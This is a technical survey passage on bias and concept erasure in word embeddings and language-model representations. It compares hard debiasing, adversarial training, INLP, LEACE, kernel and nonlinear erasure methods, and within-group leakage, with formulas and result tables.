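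Deleting the second coordinate as well would solve the problem in the example but make all four words identical. Real vectors have hundreds of coordinates, and many combinations of them correlate with gender while also carrying useful meaning. *MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020) attributes the clusters to a mismatch between the direction that debiasing removes and the direction along which gendered words spread.

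Removing more directions derived from the same word pairs does not reliably repair this mismatch. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in the short preprint *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, applied principal component analysis to the differences between paired words such as "he" and "she", then removed increasing numbers of components from three kinds of word vectors. The first component accounted for about 48% of the variation among the differences, and the first ten for over 93%. Removing the first brought the average projection onto the gender direction close to zero. WEAT scores fell more slowly than this average and sometimes rose again as more components were removed, while words lost more and more of their original neighbours. The next section covers a different approach, which is to repeatedly train a gender classifier and delete the direction it uses.

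### What the projection proof covers

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, projection can match training on an unbiased corpus, which may seem to contradict these results. When those conditions hold, no recovery test could get more gender information from the projected vectors than from vectors trained on the unbiased corpus, so projection counts as removal relative to that corpus.

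But "unbiased" here means only that words in the corpus are associated equally with both members of each listed pair. In such a corpus, "nurse" would be as strongly associated with "man" as with "woman", but it could still share most of its contexts with "receptionist" and few with "captain". A classifier could recover the original gender associations from vectors trained on that corpus, just as it does from the projected ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggested that this limit might explain Gonen and Goldberg's clusters.

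The proof therefore does not contradict the recovery results. It shows that projection can exactly equalise a word's association with chosen pairs, which is useful for someone who wants "doctor" to be no closer to "man" than to "woman". But the proof does not guarantee that a later system will be unable to infer gender from the vectors.

Ethayarajh and colleagues' criticism of WEAT weakens one of the five tests. WEAT uses cosines, which divide by the lengths of the vectors, and frequent words tend to have longer vectors. A word whose dot products with "male" and "female" are equal can therefore have unequal cosines with them if one of the two is more common in the training text. Differences in how often the names or the topic words appear could have contributed to the results for first names. The clustering, the neighbour counts and the classifier do not rely on WEAT.

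### Whether the leftover bias matters in use

Gonen and Goldberg were more concerned about systems that learn from the vectors than about analogies. Their example was a program that screens résumés. Even if the résumés never contained "he" or "she", the program could learn from past hiring decisions to favor some words with male associations, and then favor other such words too. Their classifier shows that debiased vectors contain enough information for this. They did not test a hiring system or any other application.

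In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested whether bias in word vectors predicts bias in the applications that use them. The applications were coreference resolution and hate speech detection, the latter in English and Spanish. They used two methods, each of which could increase or reduce bias in the vectors. One removed sentences that fitted or broke a stereotype from the training text, and the other moved finished word vectors closer together or further apart. They then trained a system on each set of vectors and compared WEAT with how much the system's performance differed between groups.

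Across hundreds of trained systems, WEAT had no consistent relationship with bias in the systems' output. It had a moderate positive correlation with bias in coreference when the vectors came from skip-gram, but none when they came from fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of the word. In English hate speech detection, WEAT had no overall relationship with bias. In Spanish hate speech detection, it had no positive correlation with gender bias under any condition, and with fastText vectors it correlated negatively with the gap in precision, the share of flagged messages that really were hate speech.

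Part of this may come from a mismatch between the measures. Katô and Miyao (2024) pointed out in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that the WEAT lists covered subjects such as mathematics and the arts, while the coreference test concerned occupations. They repeated the experiment with 45 sets of vectors, taking the words for changing and measuring bias from each application's own test data. The correlation with bias in coreference was then between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the standard WEAT lists. For hate speech, the correlations stayed weak even with matched words. Despite the high correlation for coreference, the system's F-score was still about 0.1 higher on sentences that fitted the stereotype when WEAT was zero.

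These studies mostly compare WEAT scores with results from applications and do not rerun the clustering or the classifier, so the finding that gender can be recovered from debiased vectors still stands. They do undermine the assumption that the amount of bias in a set of vectors predicts how much harm a system using them will do. This applies to Gonen and Goldberg's accuracies as much as to the scores they criticised. An accuracy of 88.88% is strong evidence against a claim that gender was removed, but on its own it is little help in predicting how a particular hiring program would behave.

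Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not test hard debiasing or GN-GloVe. They expected these methods to change WEAT scores but not how applications behave, because Gonen and Goldberg had found the clusters largely unchanged. This was too pessimistic for coreference, where Zhao and colleagues had already found that hard debiasing roughly halved the performance gap between stereotyped and pronoun-swapped sentences. But those sentences contain "he" or "she", so they test the associations that projection deletes.

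Dawkins built a test without such words. In "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", the word "they" refers to the nurse, and in "The nurse liked the doctor because they were beautiful" it refers to the doctor. A system that associates "beautiful" with women, and women with nursing, will do better on the first sentence. Dawkins trained a coreference system with each set of vectors and measured the gap on both kinds of test, in percentage points:

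| Vectors | Gap with "he" and "she" | Gap with "they" | Linear classifier recovers original bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 29.0 | 17.4 | 100% |
| GloVe after hard debiasing | 7.4 | 14.3 | 92.5% |
| GN-GloVe without the gender coordinate | 2.3 | 18.3 | 99.1% |
| GloVe after iterative projection | 10.0 | 22.4 | 52.9% |

Hard debiasing and GN-GloVe removed most of the gap in sentences with gendered pronouns but little or none of it in sentences without them. One would expect this pattern if the leftover associations influence the system. But Dawkins's system also used a second set of vectors, which vary with context and had not been debiased, so some of the remaining gap may come from those.

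The last row is evidence against attributing the gap to gender information that a linear classifier can recover. Iterative projection, which deletes one gender-predicting direction after another, reduced the classifier's accuracy to near chance, yet the gap with "they" was the largest in the table. Conversely, when Dawkins added sentences with swapped gender words to the system's training text, the gap for GN-GloVe fell to 2.4 points, even though a classifier recovers gender from those same vectors 99.1% of the time. With hard-debiased vectors, the same addition raised the gap to 27.0 points.

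## Training against a classifier, and guarantees against linear recovery

Hard debiasing deletes a direction that people derived from a few word pairs, but Gonen and Goldberg then used a classifier to detect gender in the rest of the vector. An obvious response is to build such a classifier into the removal procedure and also delete whatever it can detect. Researchers first did this while training networks that process text, and later did it to finished vectors, where one method has a mathematical guarantee.

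### A classifier inside the training loop

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on two tasks: predicting whether the emojis deleted from a tweet had been positive or negative, and predicting whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The networks were supposed to do this without encoding the author's race, gender or age. The race labels were estimated from authors' locations and wording, so they largely follow dialect. Every dataset was balanced, so guessing gives 50% accuracy on each attribute.

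Each network has an encoder $h$, which turns a tweet $x$ into one list of numbers, and a classifier $c$, which predicts the task label $y$ from that list. Adversarial training adds a second classifier, the adversary $a$, which predicts the protected attribute $z$ from the same list. All three train together to minimize

$$L(c(h(x)),\,y)+L(a(g_\lambda(h(x))),\,z)$$

where $L$ measures prediction error and $g_\lambda$ is a gradient-reversal layer. When the network makes a prediction, this layer passes the numbers through unchanged. When training works backwards from the error to adjust the weights, the layer multiplies the adversary's signal to the encoder by $-\lambda$. The adversary's own weights therefore change so as to predict race better, while the encoder's weights change so as to make the adversary predict it worse.

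This appeared to work, because the adversary's accuracy on race fell to about 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier, which they call the attacker, on its output. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary in the emoji network scored 49.0%. The attacker, which had the same architecture and used the same tweets for training and testing, scored 56.0%. An attacker reached 59.7% on 166,000 tweets that were not used in the adversarial training.

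The other combinations of task and attribute gave similar results, with the adversary near 50% each time:

| Task and attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

So adversarial training removed more than half of the recoverable race information in the emoji network, measured as accuracy above 50%, but very little of the gender information.

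Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by enlarging it from 300 hidden units to as many as 8,000, varying $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 5, and training up to ten adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy on race to 54.8% in the emoji network, but with ten the network could not learn its main task at all. The best setting differed between attributes, and no setting completely prevented recovery.

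The cause is only partly clear. Attackers recovered the attributes with 58% to 64% accuracy even on the encoder's training tweets, where they should have failed if the encoder had merely memorised how to hide race in those tweets. Rare words explain some of the leak, since the tweets that attackers classified consistently contained rarer words, whose vectors were seldom updated in training. Another plausible factor is that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary learns, so the adversary, unlike the attacker, never trains on fixed representations. However, periodically restarting the adversary from random weights did not help.

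Elazar and Goldberg concluded that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" as evidence of removal. The removal procedure was built to improve that score, just as hard debiasing was built to improve DirectBias, so neither score is proof of removal. A separately trained classifier is a better test, but Elazar and Goldberg noted that a similar 2018 paper on private text representations had reported only the adversary's accuracy.

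### Deleting one learned direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, kept the learned classifier but dropped the joint training, which is hard to stabilise and of no use for vectors that already exist. Their method, iterative nullspace projection or INLP, changes finished vectors in a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors.
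2. Project every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which its weighted sums are all zero.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, until no classifier does better than guessing the most common class.

For an attribute with two values, the classifier has a single weight vector $w$, and the second step is the subtraction that Schmidt used in 2015, with $w$ in place of the difference between two word vectors. The subtraction makes $w\cdot x$ zero for every vector $x$, so the old classifier becomes useless. A new classifier may still succeed, since several directions can each carry part of the information. Each new weight vector is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so later rounds never restore what earlier rounds deleted.

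Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words. Using the he–she direction, they labelled the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" as male, the 7,500 furthest towards "she" as female, and another 7,500 as neutral. A linear classifier separated the male and female words perfectly before INLP, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds.

Part of this improvement could come from deleting more directions than hard debiasing does. To check, Ravfogel and colleagues compared ten rounds of INLP with deleting ten directions taken from the word pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Linear accuracy was 54.4% after INLP and 80.7% after deleting the hand-picked directions. Both procedures use the same he–she direction, but INLP uses it only to label the words and then looks for anything that correlates with the labels.

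Ravfogel and colleagues also repeated Gonen and Goldberg's other tests. The male and female clusters disappeared almost entirely, and WEAT no longer showed significant associations between first names and career, mathematics or science words. For professions, though, the correlation between original bias and bias by neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Some of the remaining correlation may be harmless, since "chemist" can count as male-biased by this measure just because it sits near other scientific professions that originally had male associations.

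The method also works on representations from a larger network. Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to 393,423 short biographies. They used the language model BERT to turn each biography into a vector, then trained a linear classifier to predict the person's profession from it. They measured how much more often the classifier recognised a profession correctly for one gender than for the other. INLP roughly halved this gap, from 0.184 to 0.095, but profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. This took 300 INLP classifiers, each of which removes at least one dimension.

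### One projection through the class means

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) argued in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that most of those rounds are unnecessary. INLP usually gets its direction from a support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between the classes. Only the words near the gap determine that direction, so deleting it can leave most of the words in the two classes separated.

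Their alternative, mean projection, averages the vectors in each class and deletes the line through the two averages:

$$w=\mu_{+}-\mu_{-}$$

After this single projection, the two classes have the same mean. An INLP round removes only the part of $\mu_+-\mu_-$ that lies along its classifier's weight vector and leaves the rest for later rounds.

On the GloVe data, one mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male from female words to 50.6%. INLP needed 14 rounds to reach 50.51%. Adding the neutral words as a third class lowers chance accuracy to 33.3%. In that setting, mean projection reached 34.18% using two directions, and INLP reached 34.9% after 12 rounds.

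Mean projection also changed the vectors less than INLP did. Haghighatkhah and colleagues checked the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words. Mean projection replaced 8 of these 120 neighbours, while 35 rounds of INLP replaced 43.

INLP raised the vectors' correlation with human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection raised it only to 0.385. Ravfogel and colleagues had presented INLP's increase as an improvement in the quality of the vectors. Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested whether the increase depended on removing gender by deleting random directions instead. Thirty-five random projections gave an average correlation of 0.447, and one mean projection followed by 34 random ones gave 0.478. So most of the gain comes from having fewer dimensions, and the later rounds of INLP behave much like random deletion. Anyone who uses INLP to find out what a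 model does without gender would also be measuring the effect of removing those extra dimensions.

A further approach revived the contest between two players, this time with both of them linear. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) introduced R-LACE, which searches for the projection that leaves the best possible linear predictor with the largest error. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) writes the contest as

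$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P}\ \sum_{n}\ell\left(y_n,\ \theta^\top P x_n\right)$$

where $x_n$ is a representation, $y_n$ its label, $\theta$ the predictor's weights, $\ell$ the prediction error and $P$ a projection that deletes a fixed number of dimensions. The set of such projections is not convex, meaning that a mixture of two of them is generally not a projection itself, and this makes the contest harder to solve. R-LACE therefore allows mixtures during the search, alternates between improving $\theta$ and improving $P$, and turns the final mixture back into a proper projection. The vectors themselves stay fixed, unlike in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments. But the search is still a training procedure, and its success on a given dataset is something to check afterwards.

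### When no linear predictor can succeed

*LEACE* (2023) replaced the search with a formula. It first works out exactly what must be true of a set of representations for linear prediction to fail, which earlier methods had left to experiment.

Let $X$ be a representation drawn at random from the data, and let $Z$ be its label, written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. A linear predictor computes $b+AX$, where $b$ is a list of constants and $A$ a matrix of weights. The theorem states that three conditions are equivalent:

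- **Linear guardedness.** For every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.
- **Equal means.** $\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=j]=\mathbb{E}[X]$ for every class $j$.
- **Zero covariance.** No coordinate of $X$ is correlated with any entry of $Z$.

A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. It is convex if the penalty for an average of several predictions is never greater than the average of their penalties. The usual losses for training linear classifiers, including those of logistic regression and support vector machines, are convex.

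The equivalence of the last two conditions is simple algebra. For coordinate $i$ and class $j$,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,Z_j)=P(Z=j)\left(\mathbb{E}[X_i\mid Z=j]-\mathbb{E}[X_i]\right)$$

and since every class has a positive probability, the left side is zero exactly when the two means are equal.

Equal class means imply guardedness. Suppose we replace each prediction of a linear predictor with its average prediction for that class. Because the loss is convex, this cannot increase the expected loss. Because the predictor is linear, the average prediction for class $j$ is $b+A\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=j]$, which is the same for every class when the class means are equal. The replacement is then a constant predictor, so for every linear predictor, some constant does at least as well.

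The other direction uses cross-entropy, the loss that penalises a classifier by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right class. Under this loss the best constant guess gives each class its frequency in the data, $P(Z=j)$. Suppose a predictor starts there, with all of $A$ at zero. The slope of the expected loss with respect to the weights for class $j$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(P(Z=j)-Z_j)\,X\right]=P(Z=j)\left(\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=j]\right)$$

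If the mean of class $j$ differs from the overall mean, the slope is not zero, and a small change to the weights lowers the loss. So if no linear predictor improves on the constant, the means must be equal.

The theorem explains why mean projection worked so well in a single step. Mean projection makes the class means equal, which guarantees linear guardedness, although Haghighatkhah and colleagues could only show this by experiment. INLP achieves the same guardedness once its rounds have removed the difference between the means.

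### The smallest edit

Many edits make the means equal. Setting every vector to zero is one. *LEACE* looks for the edit of the form $r(x)=Px+c$, with a fixed matrix $P$ and a constant $c$, that moves the representations least. Such an edit turns the covariance between representation and label, $\Sigma_{XZ}$, into $P\Sigma_{XZ}$, so guardedness requires only that $P\Sigma_{XZ}=0$. The best edit is

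$$r(x)=x-W^{+}\,Q\,W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

with these symbols:

- $\mathbb{E}[X]$ is the mean of all representations.
- $W=(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$ is the whitening matrix. $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the representations, and multiplying by $W$ rescales them so that every direction in which they vary has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
- $^{+}$ marks the pseudoinverse, which reverses a matrix as far as possible when it has no exact inverse. Multiplying by $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening.
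- $Q=(W\Sigma_{XZ})(W\Sigma_{XZ})^{+}$ is the projection onto the directions in which the whitened representations correlate with the label.

The formula centres a representation, whitens it, picks out the part that correlates with the label, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. For two classes, this part lies along a single direction.

The whitening explains why this is the smallest edit. The axes of the whitened representation can be chosen so that the first few span everything that correlates with the label and the others are uncorrelated with it. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of these whitened coordinates. An edited coordinate that is uncorrelated with the label cannot use the first few, so losing their contribution is unavoidable. The formula removes only that contribution and keeps the others at their original weights, so they add no error.

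A four-point example in *LEACE* shows the difference from mean projection. The first coordinate is unrelated to the label, and the second is the first plus the label:

| Label | Original | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so mean projection deletes the second coordinate. LEACE instead replaces it with the value predicted from the first coordinate. Both edits hide the label, but the average squared distance from the original points is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE.

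"Smallest" here means the lowest average squared distance among edits of this form. The result holds however one weights the coordinates or combinations of them, but the smallest edit is not guaranteed to do the least harm to any particular task. If the data are already whitened, the formula reduces to deleting the difference of the class means. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) used this to prove that subtracting a concept's direction from the representations at each step, a common way to suppress the concept in a generative model, is a special case of LEACE.

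The size of an edit can change what an experiment seems to show. *LEACE* reports an amnesic-probing test that removed part of speech, with 18 categories, from BERT's representations. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. After INLP, a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by guessing the most common one. The damage to BERT's word predictions was greatest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. The INLP result may mostly reflect the loss of hundreds of dimensions.

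Of three methods applied to BERT vectors for the biographies, only LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster than R-LACE.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to the edited representation, so later layers can make the attribute linearly recoverable again. *LEACE* therefore proposes "concept scrubbing", which edits the input to every layer. The edits must be fitted in order from the first layer to the last, because each edit changes the representations that later layers produce.

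This procedure worsens a model's predictions when the model relies heavily on the removed concept. Scrubbing part of speech from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random directions left the loss at 0.69. Three of four Pythia models ended up with a higher loss than a baseline that uses only word frequencies. These figures show how much language models depend on part of speech, which is a very broad property. *LEACE* leaves experiments on narrower concepts to later work.

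The guarantee also depends on the dataset. The means are equal for the examples used to compute them, but only approximately equal for new examples from the same source, and they may differ for text from another source. Even within the dataset, means that are equal overall can differ within a subgroup. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for female nurses and male surgeons and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons, with equal numbers of each. Its mean is zero for both women and men, so LEACE would leave it unchanged, but among nurses it reveals gender perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed this problem with INLP, and in their fairness experiments they trained each classifier on members of one randomly chosen profession.

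On the biographies, LEACE reduced the gender gap in recognising professions from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the profession classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158, even though gender was still linearly guarded. Gender differences within professions are a likely explanation, because the gap compares men and women in the same profession and the guarantee does not cover comparisons within a profession.

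The guarantee covers only linear predictors scored by convex losses, so a linear classifier may still be more accurate than chance. Suppose nine women are at 1 on a line and one is at −9, while nine men are at −1 and one is at 9. Both means are zero, and logistic regression learns a weight of zero, yet the rule "positive means female" classifies 18 of the 20 correctly. These points are guarded under the definition in *LEACE*, but not under that of Ravfogel and colleagues, who defined guarding by accuracy. Haghighatkhah and colleagues had warned that outliers could make mean projection fail in this way. They proposed replacing the mean with a kind of median that guarantees a minimum number of errors, but it takes too long to compute exactly for vectors with hundreds of dimensions. The 50.6% accuracy on GloVe suggests that outliers were not a serious problem there. Nonlinear classifiers are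 a more practical concern, since a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy from vectors on which INLP had reduced linear accuracy to 49.3%.

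## What nonlinear classifiers and deeper networks still recover

A nonlinear classifier can still separate classes that are linearly guarded. Suppose class A sits at −1 and +1 on a line, and class B at −3 and +3. Both classes have a mean of zero, so the points are already linearly guarded and LEACE would not move them. Logistic regression learns a weight of zero and makes the same prediction for every point. But a classifier that uses distance from zero separates the classes perfectly, since class A is at distance 1 and class B at distance 3.

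A small neural network can compute that distance. Its hidden units typically apply the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Two such units are enough:

$$|x|=\operatorname{ReLU}(x)+\operatorname{ReLU}(-x)$$

The output layer then only has to check whether the sum is above 2.

### The same effect in word vectors

After INLP, a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this result because INLP targets only linear classifiers.

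A later test on the same word lists recovered even more. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, applied several erasure methods to GloVe vectors. They then trained a linear support vector machine and one with a radial basis function kernel, the type of curved classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used:

| Method | Linear classifier | Nonlinear classifier |
|---|---|---|
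| None | 100% | 100% |
| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| R-LACE | 53.8% | 92.5% |
| Kernelized erasure | 60.0% | 96.2% |
| Iterative gradient-based projection | 56.6% | 69.9% |

Gonen and Goldberg's classifier scored 88.88% after hard debiasing, though it used different vectors and only 1,000 training words. So against a nonlinear classifier, INLP offers no clear improvement over hard debiasing, the method it was meant to replace.

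### What later layers can do

The four-point example also shows why erasing an attribute from one layer of a network may not keep it out of the next. A linear classifier learns nothing from $x$, but the hidden layer turns $x$ into numbers whose sum averages 1 for class A and 3 for class B, so a linear classifier applied to those numbers succeeds. In a transformer, later layers also use information from other positions in the text, which an edit at one position does not change.

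For this reason, Ravfogel and colleagues put their projection just before a network's last layer, which is linear. They trained the network on its main task, froze it, applied INLP to the last layer's input and retrained only that layer. This works as long as nothing nonlinear is applied to the edited vectors.

Most erasure experiments on contextual encoders such as BERT edit only the final vector for each text. Even a perfect edit of this kind removes gender only from those vectors, not from BERT, because the model's weights don't change.

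### Erasing in a larger space

One response is to give a linear method nonlinear features to work with. A kernel is a similarity function that equals a dot product in a longer list of features. For two numbers $x$ and $y$,

$$(xy+1)^2=x^2y^2+2xy+1$$

is the dot product of $(x^2,\sqrt2\,x,\,1)$ and $(y^2,\sqrt2\,y,\,1)$. In the four-point example, the first feature averages 1 for class A and 9 for class B, so a linear method can find it and delete it.

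*Kernelized Concept Erasure* runs the contest from R-LACE in the feature space of a chosen kernel. It then has to turn the edited features back into ordinary vectors, which is not always possible. For example, if the edit changes $x^2$ to 5 for every point but leaves $x$ at 1, no number has both features. The paper therefore trains a second network to produce vectors whose features are as close as possible to the edited ones.

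Before erasure, classifiers predicted gender from GloVe vectors with over 99% accuracy, whichever kernel they used. After erasure, a classifier with the same kernel and settings as the erasure averaged between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. But other classifiers could still recover gender. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a polynomial classifier with the same settings scored 59%, and one with different settings scored 98%. A network with one hidden layer scored 97% regardless of the kernel used for erasure, and combining kernels did not help. These results contradict the paper's hypothesis that a single well-chosen kernel would capture all the gender information.

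On the WEAT association test, the effect size for first names with science and arts words fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 for every kernel, including the linear one. Someone who relied on WEAT would have concluded that about half the bias was gone, even though a small network could still identify gender almost perfectly.

Iterative gradient-based projection, the method of Iskander and colleagues, uses a neural network in place of a fixed kernel. The network $f$ gives a positive score for one gender and a negative score for the other. The method moves each vector to approximately where $f$ is undecided:

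$$x'=x-\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

Here $\nabla f(x)$ is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The method then trains a new network on the moved vectors and repeats the step. If $f$ is linear, the step is the subtraction that INLP performs. The 69.9% in the table is much better than the other methods' results, but still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Matching whole distributions

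If the vectors for both classes had exactly the same distribution, no classifier of any kind could tell them apart. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, pursued this with a method called LEOPARD. It searches for a projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions and makes the two distributions as similar as possible. The measure of similarity is the maximum mean discrepancy:

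$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(a,a')+\mathbb{E}\,k(b,b')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b)$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are projected vectors from one class, $b$ and $b'$ are from the other, and $k$ is a Gaussian kernel, which is near 1 for close vectors and near 0 for distant ones. With this kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the four points, with $k(x,y)=e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, the discrepancy is 0.93 even though the class means are equal. Only a projection that deletes the whole line would bring it to zero.

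The more effective version of LEOPARD first removes linear information with a projection derived from LEACE. On GloVe it reduced a neural network's accuracy on gender from 100% to 51.8%, while the vectors' correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64. The cost was much higher for BERT vectors of the short biographies:

| BERT vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
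| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Kernelized erasure had lowered accuracy at predicting profession only from 76.9% to 74.2% on the same kind of vectors. But on word vectors, the method had not stopped a small network from recovering the information it was meant to remove.

Saillenfest and Lemberger tested for gender with one standard type of neural network. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that such a test can be too weak. In one trial, neural networks did no better than guessing on the edited vectors, while a support vector machine scored about 80%. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The edited vectors had still contained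 the information, but the networks had been hard to train on it.

Akbari and colleagues therefore ran three neural networks and seven support vector machines each time and reported the highest accuracy of the ten. For the best earlier method in each comparison, that accuracy was still 8 to 14 percentage points above guessing. The comparisons included methods that fine-tune BERT's weights, but not LEOPARD, so its 54.1% has not been checked in the same way.

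Their own method, Obliviator, measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. This adds up the squared covariances between functions of the representation and functions of the attribute, and with suitable kernels it is zero only if the two are independent. In each round, a small network turns the current representation $X_i$ into a new one, $Z$, by minimizing

$$\text{HSIC}(Z,S)-\tau_x\,\text{HSIC}(Z,X)-\tau_i\,\text{HSIC}(Z,X_i)-\tau_y\,\text{HSIC}(Z,Y)$$

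$S$ is the attribute to erase, $X$ is the original representation, $Y$ is the label of the main task, and the $\tau$ values are weights. If there are no task labels, the last term drops out. The second step is to find functions of $Z$ that have zero covariance with $S$ but preserve as much of the other information as possible. Their values become the input to the next round.

Obliviator reduced the ten classifiers to about guessing level on all three of its datasets. A network trained in a single stage with the same objective did not reduce them that far. The HSIC value is only an estimate from a sample, so the evidence for independence still comes from the classifiers. A deeper network and random forests, which combine many decision trees, recovered no more than the original ten. By the end, the deeper network could barely fit its own training examples, so its poor performance is less likely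 to be just a failure to generalize.

### What independence costs

Because Obliviator works gradually, it shows how much useful information disappears as protection increases. Akbari and colleagues erased race, which the data label by dialect, from representations of tweets and measured how well a classifier could still predict sentiment. They varied the share of happy tweets in African-American English and reversed the proportion for sad tweets:

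| Race accuracy after erasure | 50% of happy tweets | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Lowering race accuracy to 55% reduced sentiment accuracy by less than one point with balanced data, but by almost 15 points with the 80% split. Akbari and colleagues attribute the difference to the skewed sample, which distorts the estimate of how race and sentiment depend on each other.

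Making a representation fully independent of an attribute also removes any useful information that depends on the attribute, and this limits accuracy no matter how good the estimate is. For example, two groups might have 100 tweets each, with 80 happy tweets in the first and 20 in the second. A classifier that reads a representation independent of the group must call the same share of tweets happy in both. If it calls 50 happy in each, it makes at least 30 mistakes per group, so its accuracy is at most 70%, and no other share does better. With 60 and 40 happy tweets the limit is 90%, and with equal numbers there is no such limit.

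How close a method gets to this limit depends on the representation. Akbari and colleagues erased gender from biography vectors, using profession labels to protect information about profession. Afterward, vectors from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model predicted profession only slightly less accurately, while BERT vectors lost more accuracy. They conclude that the loss partly reflects what a particular model has learned, not only how gender and profession are related in the world. Because the labels protect only information about profession, the result may not hold for other uses of the vectors.

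### Leakage within task groups

LEACE can leave gender predictable within a profession even when it hides gender across the whole dataset. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that some of this leakage is unavoidable. If the task and the attribute are associated, a linearly guarded representation that keeps a linear signal for the task must reveal the attribute within at least one task group.

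One of their datasets shows why. It has 19,237 chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide is a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. A collapsed lung appears in about 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. Suppose a score averages 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, with or without a tube. Linear guardedness requires the same average score for both tube groups, and one way to achieve this is to lower the score of every image with a tube by 0.77:

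| | Lung not collapsed | Lung collapsed | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tube | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Tube, before erasure | 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Tube, after erasure | −0.77 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Among patients with a collapsed lung, a low score now suggests a tube. The diagnosis has also become harder, because a collapsed lung with a tube scores 0.23, close to the 0 of a patient with neither. He and colleagues also show that full independence does not solve the problem, because anyone who knows the diagnosis can learn something about the tube from any representation that is independent of the tube but still informative about the lung.

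The tests used image encoders, but the algebra applies equally to text. On 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, such leakage remained after LEACE in all four encoders. Results for the whole population and results within task groups differed more as the two attributes became more strongly associated.

The X-rays show how a population-wide test can mislead. He and colleagues measured leakage by how often an attacker ranks a random image with a tube above a random image without one, counting ties as half. An attacker who knew only the diagnosis would score about 0.89. After LEACE, an attacker with only the vectors scored lower, but an attacker could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. An auditor who saw only the lower score might conclude that the vectors reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

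He and colleagues propose a variant of LEACE that equalizes the means within each task group but does not remove the association between groups. On the X-rays, it restored most of the diagnostic performance that linear models had lost to LEACE, and its leakage within groups stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. The recipient can still infer from the diagnosis what it indicates about the tube, but a hospital that shares the vectors for diagnosis could not prevent that anyway.

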